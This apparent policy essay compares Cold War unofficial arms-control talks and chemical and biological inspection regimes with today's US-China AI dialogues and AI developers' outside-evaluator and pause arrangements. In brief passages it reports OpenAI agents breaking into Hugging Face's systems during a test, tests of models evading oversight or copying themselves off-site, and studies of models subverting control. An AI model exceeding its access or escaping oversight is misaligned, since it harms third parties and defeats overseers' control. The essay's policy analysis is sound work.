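The scientists discussed how far each side could check the other without sending inspectors. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa asked why Americans praised missile submarines, which are hard to find, but worried about mobile land-based Soviet missiles. Rathjens answered that a rival can count submarines while they are being built. A country may therefore hide where its missiles are to protect them from attack, as long as its rivals can still count them.

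Officials in Washington were thinking about the same problems, so these similarities do not prove that the treaty's terms came from the meeting. But the meeting could have influenced the treaty directly, because two participants who had heard how the other side's experts thought about the problem later took part in the negotiations. Kissinger became Richard Nixon's national security adviser just over a year after the meeting and ran the American side, and Shchukin joined the Soviet delegation.

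### The dispute over inspections

Private talks can also mislead governments. In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. American officials wanted the right to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors, because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The two sides disagreed about how many inspections to allow each year.

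In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Kennedy that he would accept a small quota of inspections. He believed that Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that between two and four would be enough. Kennedy (1963) replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that, according to Dean, the only number he had mentioned was between eight and ten. The United States had previously insisted on between twelve and twenty, so Kennedy thought he had already made a large concession. Khrushchev answered that he would allow two or three, the number Moscow had offered some time before.

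Some later accounts also blame a private conversation in which Wiesner, then Kennedy's adviser, encouraged the Soviet scientist Yevgeny Fyodorov to expect a compromise at a low number. In his letter, Kennedy attributes the disputed number to a conversation between two officials and does not mention Wiesner's. This makes the dispute a weaker example of the dangers of unofficial talks than it first appears.

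The same letter does record a confusion, which began at Pugwash, over who had proposed the "black box", a sealed seismic station that would record tremors without a crew, and whether the United States had accepted it. Scientists had discussed the idea at a conference in London in September 1962. Khrushchev took it to be a British proposal that the United States had accepted, while Kennedy had heard that it was a Soviet proposal. Kennedy explained that the American scientists who signed a statement about it did not represent the government, had not discussed it with responsible officials, and included no seismologists. Their signatures meant only that the idea deserved further study.

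The dispute over numbers embarrassed Khrushchev. Cousins, the founder of the Dartmouth talks, visited him in April 1963 and later recalled him complaining that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three inspections because he thought that would secure a treaty, only for the Americans to ask for eight. It is less clear that the misunderstanding prevented a full ban, since Khrushchev had told Kennedy that he considered inspection unnecessary in principle, and many American senators wanted more inspections. In August 1963 the two countries signed a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that had made inspectors necessary. Seismologists later did much more to narrow that disagreement by improving the measurements.

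### Participants who answered to the state

A common objection to these talks is that Soviet scientists could not speak freely. According to Rani, the Soviet government hoped to use Pugwash for propaganda and tried, with mixed success, to direct its delegation. The National Security Archive reports that the observers in Moscow included a general from the General Staff, a KGB colonel and a Foreign Ministry staff member. They sat in the back row and did not join the discussion. This was closer to Track 1.5 than to Track II, at least on the Soviet side.

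But a government also reads the reports of the people it supervises closely. The general in the back row was the General Staff's liaison with the Foreign Ministry on disarmament, so he could hear the American argument and take it back to the people who would have to plan for a treaty. An independent Soviet critic might have spoken more freely without reaching anyone in government. The Americans had official readers too, and a CIA comment on the invitation went to the White House.

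People in Moscow wanted different things, even under state control. Soviet scientists had told their American contacts that their greatest difficulty was the military, which always seemed to have "an inside track to Kosygin's ear", according to a CIA comment that the National Security Council circulated. Meeting well-connected Americans could give these scientists arguments to use at home. Kissinger, speaking in Moscow, made a similar point about Washington, where he said a credible outside voice could sometimes tip the balance between competing bureaucracies.

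Close supervision could even make a casual remark more informative. At lunch on the first day, the historian Vladimir Khvostov, a former adviser to the Foreign Ministry, told Kissinger he thought Moscow would be flexible on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The two governments were then arguing over who would inspect West European reactors. Three weeks later they presented identical drafts that dealt with the issue. They were already close to agreement, so Khvostov's remark probably changed nothing. But it was accurate, and a scientist with no official contacts could not have known it.

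The trade-off for this access was that the Americans learned rather little about Soviet weapons. They described their own planned defence in some detail and asked what several Soviet systems were for. Rathjens asked whether the "Tallinn line", a chain of new sites in the north-western Soviet Union, was meant to stop bombers, missiles or both, and warned that Washington would probably prepare for both if nobody told it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences minutes record no answer. American intelligence later concluded that the line was a defence against aircraft.

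## Unofficial talks on AI between Chinese and Western experts

Private talks on AI between Chinese and Western experts resemble the Soviet-American ones in some ways. Many participants have contacts in government, and some assume that intelligence services are listening. But an agreement on AI would also need the companies that build the models, and Chinese companies have often been missing from the talks.

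*The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety, lists eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues between China and Western countries since 2022. The list includes only dialogues focused on AI, and just two of the eight dealt mainly with the safety of frontier models.

### The main channels

One of the oldest channels is between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They have convened experts on AI and national security since 2019 (MacCarthy and Schonander, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, 2026). The group has worked on a shared glossary, and in 2026 Brookings published a report on a common understanding of the risks from non-state actors, such as terrorists who use AI. The subject was a shrewd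 choice because neither government has to admit that it is the danger. Ryan Hass of Brookings and R. David Edelman looked back on seven years of the talks in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), and also discussed shared concerns about cyberattacks and biological risks.

CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, also held four meetings of Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025. CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) describes these meetings.

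Another series deals with military AI and comes closest to drafting a testing standard. INHR, a non-profit that convenes talks on this subject, probably organised it, although DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* does not name the organiser. Two American participants, retired general Jack Shanahan and a former senior official who stayed anonymous, described the talks before a meeting in Thailand in May 2024.

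The former official said the Chinese participants at first wanted to agree on broad principles. So the group acted out a crisis between two imaginary countries, in which an algorithm's mistake led a weapon to shoot down a plane and kill its pilot. The players saw that the pilot's country would never believe an algorithm was to blame. The weapon's owner could only hope to prove it with records of how it had built and tested the system, which a principle such as "humans stay in control" would not provide.

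The group then tried to define an autonomous weapon. Shanahan said the two sides misunderstood each other until they wrote their definitions down, partly because the Americans said "system" where the Chinese used a word closer to "platform". They next worked on guidelines for testing, including how a country should investigate an accident when it won't let foreign inspectors in. In one session a Chinese official, who may have been joking, proposed a safety level of 75%. Although the two sides had agreed on what to measure, the Americans were shocked at the idea of accepting a one in four chance of an accident.

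AI companies took part in a third channel. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mainly in the Middle East, convened the meetings, and the American, British and Chinese governments knew about them. The participants discussed technical cooperation and policy proposals but published nothing. They planned to discuss next how to make AI systems follow each society's laws and norms.

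The non-profit Safe AI Forum runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), whose participants are mostly scientists. Its leading members include Bengio and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua. The group met near Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in 2025. Unlike the Geneva group, it publishes statements that participants sign. The Beijing statement proposed red lines for AI development.

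Guest and colleagues write that confidentiality makes it easier for people to attend and speak freely, but warn that a secret guest list can make a dialogue less credible. A public statement also lets each country's researchers see that the other side is worried, so they have less reason to assume that it won't match their precautions. Heide, one of the three authors, went on to lead the Safe AI Forum, so IDAIS is partly a test of their advice.

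Other channels publish less about their membership. Singer convenes Carnegie's talks between American and Chinese AI experts. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations has run a dialogue on the digital economy since 2019, at first with a Chinese cybersecurity forum, according to its *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy*. AI Safety Connect brings together people from many countries at events held alongside international AI summits and UN meetings, so it is closer to a meeting place than a bilateral channel.

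### Diplomats, engineers and missing companies

Xu and Sun (2024) complained in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* that most participants in recent Track II talks on AI were foreign policy and military professionals, and that few came from science or industry. Sun works at CISS, so he probably had inside knowledge of at least one of the talks.

Public information about the talks mostly supports the complaint. By Concordia AI's count, six of eight dialogues were not mainly about frontier safety, and the Brookings and military series both started from national security. The Geneva meetings and IDAIS are the clear exceptions. However, full participant lists are rarely public, so outsiders cannot reliably calculate the ratio of diplomats to engineers.

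Xu and Sun hoped that scientists would keep to technical matters such as benchmarks and testing protocols and be less alarmist about existential risk. Their hope for less alarmism looks doubtful. The Financial Times reported that in late 2023 Yao and other Chinese scientists joined Western academics in signing a statement that advanced AI would endanger humanity's existence within decades. The signatories also went well beyond testing protocols, asking for an international regulator, compulsory audits and shutdown procedures.

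Former officials are also useful because they know people in government. The American members of the military series met Pentagon officials before going to Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards. The anonymous participant told DefenseScoop that people like him could "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues. An engineer may be better at judging whether two test scores are comparable, but might not know anyone in government who needs the answer.

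The absence of Chinese companies is a more serious problem. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part in the Geneva talks, and neither did Google DeepMind, although it received a briefing. One participant told the Financial Times that there was "no way" to set international AI safety standards without agreement among the group. If that was right, the group was incomplete, because nobody in it could say what a large Chinese developer would accept.

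Chinese companies have joined other work with Western experts. Some signed the IDAIS statement from Beijing, according to *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024). Staff from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, a non-governmental body, published two standards for testing the security of generative AI. Concordia AI reports that the companies that wrote or reviewed them included Baidu, Tencent, iFLYTEK and Ant Group, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Ant Group employees wrote most of the standard on language models.

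So Chinese companies do not seem to object to working with American rivals. They may prefer committees that draft a specific document to private discussions of extreme risks, or they may simply receive more invitations to standards work. None of these accounts mentions DeepSeek, one of the most important Chinese developers. In an article CISS published in September 2026, its deputy director, Xiao Qian, writes that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has begun to speak openly about preparing for artificial general intelligence.

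The Chinese side also relies heavily on Tsinghua University. Tsinghua's CISS co-hosts the Brookings and European talks, and the university sent people to Geneva. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) named Yao, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, among the leading figures in the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in its dealings with foreign AI institutes. All three hold positions at Tsinghua or have long-standing ties to it. Such people can get an idea to senior officials quickly, but a Western expert who hears the same view in three dialogues may be hearing it from the same small circle.

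### What rivals can safely discuss

Governments and companies worry that their experts will reveal sensitive information. Guest and Williams, writing for the US think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguish two dangers. "Proliferation" means spreading knowledge of how to build models with offensive or dual-use abilities, such as writing code for cyberattacks. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" means revealing how good a country's or company's models already are when its government would rather keep that secret.

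A participant can cause the second without explaining anything technical. Suppose a Chinese expert thinks there is a 20% chance that an American company has an unreleased model that can design a pathogen. An American participant, wanting only to show that his company is careful, tells her that it has started testing for this ability. If she assumes that a company with such a model would run these tests 90% of the time, and a company without one 30% of the time, she should raise her estimate to about 43% (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, divided by 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42).

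If every company had to run the test, hearing about it would not change her estimate of 20%. A common testing standard would therefore make some of these conversations safer.

Guest and Williams sort possible topics into seven themes. In each, the risk rises when participants go beyond published information or into technical detail.

| Theme | Safer to discuss | More likely to help a rival |
|---|---|---|
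| Developers' practices | How to organise risk assessments, outside audits and red teams | Why a company has suddenly tightened its precautions |
| National rules | Lessons from regulating AI | Dangers seen in unreleased models |
| International rules | Which risks need joint action; what a red line requires | Unpublished experiments that support a proposal |
| Spread to third countries | When researchers should withhold results; possible joint institutions | How a company protects its model from theft |
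| Routes to catastrophe | Published research on accidents and misuse | New problems found in unreleased models |
| Safety techniques | Detecting abnormal behaviour; keeping a model from seeking power | Training methods that also make a model more useful |
| Evaluations | How much access auditors need; tests of whether a model can evade oversight | Tests of whether a model can help make weapons |

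The row on safety techniques is included because some techniques that make a rival's model safer also make it more useful for other purposes. Training a model on human feedback makes it easier to control, but also better at whatever its owner wants, including military work. Methods for blocking misuse raise another problem. Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", so a filter an American engineer designed to block questions about nerve gas might also help block questions about politics.

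The row on evaluations matters most for an agreement on thresholds. Testers have to elicit a dangerous ability before they can measure it, so describing a test well partly reveals how to get dangerous help from the model. Guest and Williams think it is safer to share tests of what they call evasive capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself to a server its developer doesn't control. A rival would have less use for a model that could escape the rival's control too.

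Even these tests carry some risk. METR's methods for measuring whether a model can act independently could help someone build a better AI agent. Some advice on testing applies only to models above a certain capability level, so anyone who offers it reveals that they have such a model.

MacCarthy and Schonander are more optimistic. They think the two countries should be able to exchange information on the best ways to red-team models for biological and chemical weapons, much as the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on verification technology. The comparison is only partly convincing, because learning how to get weapons advice out of a model might help somebody build a weapon, while learning how to count missiles from a satellite does not. Experts could still discuss how many testers to use, how long to give them and how to score the answers without sharing the prompts, though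 withholding the prompts would make their scores harder to compare.

Some disclosure could benefit both sides. Military planners often assume the worst about a rival, so a government that knows little about the other's models may race against an imaginary lead. Accurate information might reassure it, but might also show it that it is slightly behind and make it hurry. Guest and Williams cite two mathematical models of such races. In one, more disclosure makes the race more dangerous, while in the other this happens only if a small lead greatly improves a competitor's chance of winning. Guest and Williams conclude that the effect on racing is unclear and that national security is the stronger reason for caution.

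### Secrecy laws and the dispute over copying

The law restricts these conversations too. Under American export rules, telling a foreign national about controlled technology can count as an export, even in informal conversation. Published information is generally exempt, so American participants have good reason to discuss only publicly available papers. China's revised state secrets law, in force since May 2024, also protects "work secrets", which are information held by public bodies that isn't a state secret but could cause harm if disclosed. It is hard to know in advance what counts as a work secret, so a researcher at a state-backed laboratory may decide it is safest to say very little.

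China also introduced new export controls on AI in 2026. In October, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* argued that the controls would not end the release of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This matters for the talks because experts from both countries can test such models without asking the developers for anything secret.

Joint tests of unreleased models would be much more sensitive. Some Chinese experts fear that American intelligence would use such tests to collect information on Chinese companies, according to a Track II participant in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* (May 2026). They would probably refuse any "white-box" inspection, in which outsiders examine a model's parameters, code or training data. Some of the same observers doubt that a "black-box" test, in which outsiders see only the model's answers, would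 be enough to verify a promise.

American companies have also become nervous about sharing their models' answers. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, copying some of its ability without seeing its parameters. Shortly before the September 2026 summit, the Trump administration accused Chinese companies of doing this to leading American models and threatened sanctions, KPBS reported. If a Chinese laboratory proposed sending an American model thousands of difficult questions and keeping the answers, this would look a lot like distillation to a suspicious official, even if the purpose was to compare safety tests. The laboratories could reduce this worry by agreeing on a small set of questions in advance and sharing only the scores.

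### How participants judged the talks in 2026

Many people who took part in these talks in 2026 thought they were going well, even though relations between the governments were poor. KPBS interviewed several of them in September. Samm Sacks, the specialist in Chinese technology, said her discussions that summer had been "very substantive" and that both sides felt vulnerable to what AI might do. Shanahan said his Chinese counterparts admitted that China was behind in some areas but had come to think AI too important not to discuss. Scott Kennedy of CSIS made a more modest claim, that the talks helped him understand how each government makes decisions and how it might react. All three take part in such talks, so they are likely to judge them favorably.

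The participant who wrote for Geopolitechs also enjoyed the debates but described a deeper disagreement. Many Chinese participants used "AI safety" to mean problems that already exist, such as content rules, copyright, the registration of models and access to American chips. The Americans wanted to discuss catastrophes and models that escape human control. The Chinese term for AI safety also covers security, which adds to the confusion. Some Chinese experts asked why a country with no national AI law should lead the conversation. The Americans replied that California has a law on frontier AI and that existing consumer law also applies.

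Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), which followed a large AI conference in Shanghai that July, cited this difference as a reason to choose topics carefully. It expected proposals about loss of control to make no progress with Chinese authorities, and saw better prospects for joint work against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. The Brookings report on non-state actors fits this advice. But Chinese priorities may be changing, since Concordia AI reported in September that China's AI regulator had itself raised the risk of losing control. American experts would therefore be unwise to drop the subject because of a judgement made in July.

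According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese participants also feared that China could accept real limits, only for Congress or a later president to abandon the deal and accuse China of breaking it. Others worried that a two-country arrangement would offend the developing countries that Beijing hopes to represent at the UN. Better technical proposals would do little to remove either concern.

Some participants told KPBS that the Trump administration was less engaged with the talks than earlier administrations had been, which made their work harder. The Geopolitechs writer similarly wrote that Washington had concentrated on chips and computing power for most of the previous year, and that official interest in AI safety talks had seemed largely frozen until April 2026. By then Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. He thought the alarm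 this caused had helped put AI on the agenda for the May summit in Beijing.

The official dialogue means the private groups again have government officials who can use their work. Sarah Beran, the incoming president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, said before the September summit that her committee would meet within a couple of months. The committee was trying to plan that meeting around whatever the two presidents said about AI.

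## Bringing companies into an agreement

Private companies sometimes have to comply with arms control treaties that governments sign, because factories that make ordinary products could also make weapons. Chemical companies helped shape the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and let inspectors in. In 2001, the United States rejected an inspection protocol for biological weapons that American drug companies disliked. AI developers share some of the drug companies' reasons to refuse inspection, but since the summer of 2026 they have also shared some of the chemical companies' reasons to accept it.

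### How chemical companies came to accept inspectors

Makers of pesticides and plastics use some of the same chemicals as makers of nerve gas, so nobody could enforce a ban on chemical weapons without visiting private factories. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association advised American negotiators while the treaty was still a rough draft. In September 1989, at the US government's suggestion, Australia hosted a conference in Canberra for officials and company representatives from more than 60 countries. The company representatives publicly backed a ban.

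From the late 1980s, more than a dozen countries also ran national trial inspections, in which their own officials acted as international inspectors at a working plant. They reported the results to the negotiators in Geneva. The trials helped to show that inspectors don't need to see much. To check that a plant isn't making an ingredient of nerve gas, they can read its stock records, follow the pipes and test samples for listed chemicals. They rarely need to know the catalyst or the exact temperature, which the company is more likely to want to hide.

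Negotiators sorted chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them, then set yearly amounts above which a country must declare a site and accept routine inspections.

| Group | Example | Declare above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents and close ingredients | Sarin | 100 grams for research or medicine; 1 tonne is the most a country may hold | Every declared site |
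| Schedule 2: ingredients with modest industrial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks | 1 tonne for most; 100 kg or 1 kg for the most toxic | 10 tonnes for most; 1 tonne or 10 kg for the most toxic |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | 200 tonnes; 30 tonnes for some that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

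A plant manager can work out from the accounts which rules apply.

Members can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, including undeclared sites. To address fears of spying, the convention allows managed access, which British officials had practised at their own sensitive sites. The host may cover equipment, remove papers, switch off screens and restrict the analysis of samples to the listed chemicals. It may also let inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of opening them all. But if it hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it hid does not breach the convention. Inspectors made several thousand routine visits to industry in the convention's first 25 years, but no member requested a challenge inspection, so the rules for the most difficult cases have had little real use.

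### Why the biological protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but provides no inspectors. In 1995 diplomats began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations and visits. Their draft in the spring of 2001 was fairly mild. It allowed up to four inspectors to spend two days at a randomly chosen site, and the host would decide how much they saw. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, the drug companies' lobby, had opposed routine visits for years. In July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the negotiators that the United States could not support the text. He said it would do little to deter cheating and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

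Part of the difference was technical. Bacteria that double every half hour multiply about a thousandfold in five hours, so a country could keep a small vial instead of a stockpile, and a tonnage threshold would miss it. Workers can also make a vaccine and a weapon in the same fermenter and sterilise it afterwards. Inspectors would therefore have had to ask about strains, growth conditions and purposes, which include some of a drug company's most valuable secrets, and any sample they took might have contained the company's production strain.

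Chemical companies had also learned how damaging a scandal could be. In February 1989 Union Carbide agreed to pay $470 million over the gas leak that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984. A month earlier, newspapers had reported that a West German company, Imhausen-Chemie, was helping Libya build a poison gas plant. An honest chemical company could benefit from an inspection that found nothing wrong. Drug companies had had no such scandal, and worried that an inspection would itself make people suspect them.

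Staying outside the chemical convention was expensive too. Three years after the convention took effect, members had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. The American chemical industry estimated that it could lose as much as $600 million a year in sales if the Senate refused to ratify, and it lobbied hard for approval. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, the month it took effect. Drug companies faced no comparable loss if the biological protocol failed.

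Finally, chemical companies took part while diplomats could still change the treaty text. Several countries held practice visits for the biological protocol, but the United States ran no comparable series of trials with its drug companies. In May 2001 the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, published *House of Cards*, for which Amy Smithson had convened experts from industry and research. The experts thought the proposed inspection teams were too small and the visits too short to find much, and they wanted field trials. Their advice was useful, but it came after six years of negotiation and only two months before the United States rejected the protocol.

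Rejecting the protocol was mostly the American government's own decision. The drug companies made it an easy one, since no American industry was asking for the protocol. Britain and Germany also had large drug companies, but their governments were ready to keep working from the draft. Parts of the American government had their own secrets to protect. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed classified biodefence projects that inspections might have exposed, including a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. The administration also announced that year that it would leave the ABM Treaty, so it hardly needed lobbying to be sceptical of arms control.

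The government's wishes mattered just as much in the chemical case. As vice-president, George H. W. Bush presented an American draft of the ban in Geneva in 1984. Even so, a 1998 US law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country.

### What AI developers have offered each other

AI developers are technically closer to the drug companies, because much of what makes a model valuable or dangerous is knowledge. An official can count computing chips roughly as an inspector counts tonnes, but an evaluator who learns how a company trains its models still knows it after leaving. The developers' reputation, however, now resembles that of the chemical industry in 1989. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, while taking a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued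 OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

The developers had already begun to cooperate. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum publishes technical work on testing, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It is a trade body with no power to make a member delay a model, and all six companies are American.

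Anthropic and OpenAI have also run their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed. They published results from this first exchange in August 2025. OpenAI found, for instance, that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of a set of factual questions when uncertain, while OpenAI's models answered more often and gave more wrong answers. Each company had reason to look for faults in the other's models, and publishing the results let outsiders compare their methods.

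In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed making tests of each other's models part of a legally binding agreement. Each would get ordinary commercial access to the other's released models and promise not to keep the other's data, according to UDN's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*. It is unclear whether they signed. UDN places the talks earlier in the year, while Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* described them as ongoing. Both relied on the same report in The Information. Excluding unreleased models would be a serious limit, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased model.

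Employees of AI companies have asked for measures that the companies cannot arrange between themselves. In July 2026 more than 1,300 of them, including Anthropic's Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*). The signatories did not promise to delay anything themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that one of them, OpenAI's Leo Gao, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that developers must coordinate to slow down.

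### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that the evaluators could check the companies' promises and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek coordination with rivals such as China. Amodei said Anthropic would take the first step on its own, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment.

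Arguments began when the parties had to agree on terms. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. One idea was to have employees watch the evaluators. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports.

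Ten days later, Anthropic announced terms much closer to its promise. Six employees of the evaluator METR have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains that Anthropic may require redactions in narrow categories but cannot veto METR's findings, and that METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

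Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic has three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. The approval requirement is awkward here because governments would particularly want an independent opinion on these weapons.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will examine models during training. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert attempts to control them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says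 that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

These terms fall short of what Altman promised. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, and chooses which employees its team may interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The company also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the partners credible and the work valuable but concluded that the programme does not meet the pledge. That seems fair, though four months with six people is still much more than outsiders had before. When METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, they first planned to spend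 two days there but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

The new arrangements look like an early form of managed access. In both, a host shields its secrets and outsiders see enough to reach a conclusion. The main difference is who sends the outsiders. Chemical inspectors work for an international organisation that the companies did not choose and cannot dismiss, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI pick their evaluators and can decline to invite them again. METR and Redwood said that nothing else important to their conclusions was cut from the report on July's investigation, but admitted that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it.

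A government that hides something at a chemical plant also has to offer other evidence that the hidden thing is innocent. When an AI company redacts something, METR can complain in public, which embarrasses the company but does not by itself give readers the missing evidence. A rule like the chemical one would be sensible here. For example, if Anthropic withheld a model's architecture, the rule could require it to run a test of METR's choice on the part METR was worried about.

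### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to have both an internal team and an external auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. A committee of independent directors will receive the reports. The accord creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

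Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies promised to meet regularly and develop standards, but did not agree on a common auditor or a single method of testing. Six auditors could therefore approve six companies on different grounds. No Chinese company signed, and a Chinese official who read all six reports would have trouble saying what American companies had agreed to do.

Most of the work under the accord is still to be done. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates that the administration's AI task force set when it met the signatories on 3 December. By the end of 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance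 by then. OpenAI counts its November agreements towards its commitments under the accord. Anthropic's arrangement with METR also came after the accord, but Amodei had promised it more than two weeks before the accord.

### When rivals agree to wait

An evaluator can report that a company is moving too fast, but the company may still be afraid to slow down alone. Suppose two developers each gain 10 if both delay a risky model and 4 if both rush it out. If only one rushes, that developer gains 12 and the other gains nothing. Each does better by rushing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer delaying together to rushing together.

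An auditor could change this. If the auditor catches a cheat with probability *p*, and the other developer then rushes too, cheating is worth 12(1 − *p*) + 4*p*, which is less than 10 when *p* is above 0.25. If getting there first were worth 20 instead of 12, *p* would have to be above 0.625.

A joint delay enforced by an auditor also looks like a cartel. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But courts ordinarily treat an agreement to limit output as illegal in itself, whatever its purpose, and companies that agree not to release products are limiting output.

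Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a danger test stops work on it and its rivals stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is small because there is no agreement. A formal pact carries the most legal risk. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend than a pact, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. To make a pact work, companies would want terms on notification, checks and penalties, and a plaintiff could use those terms to prove that the pact existed.

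Safety may not be an adequate defence under antitrust law. In 1978 an association of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court rejected the defence. A judge might be more sympathetic to an agreement about models that could help to cause a catastrophe. But private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government approves of the agreement, so a company's lawyers may well advise against relying on that defence.

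Government could solve much of this. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Anthropic has asked for guidance on safety work in particular, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). The FTC has also opened an industry-wide investigation of AI labs, which has probably made their lawyers more cautious. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require a halt when a model crosses a specified capability threshold, because companies that halt to obey a law are not conspiring. The chemical companies were in a similar position, since governments wrote the rules on what to declare and when to admit inspectors, and the companies never had to agree on them with each other.

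In the meantime, an independent convenor, such as a university or think tank, can collect confidential test results and return only what each company needs to know. It can also keep prices and release dates off the agenda, and publish a testing method that each company decides for itself whether to adopt. Companies may also use its meetings to prepare a joint request for regulation, because American law generally protects competitors who lobby the government together, even for rules they could not lawfully agree on among themselves.

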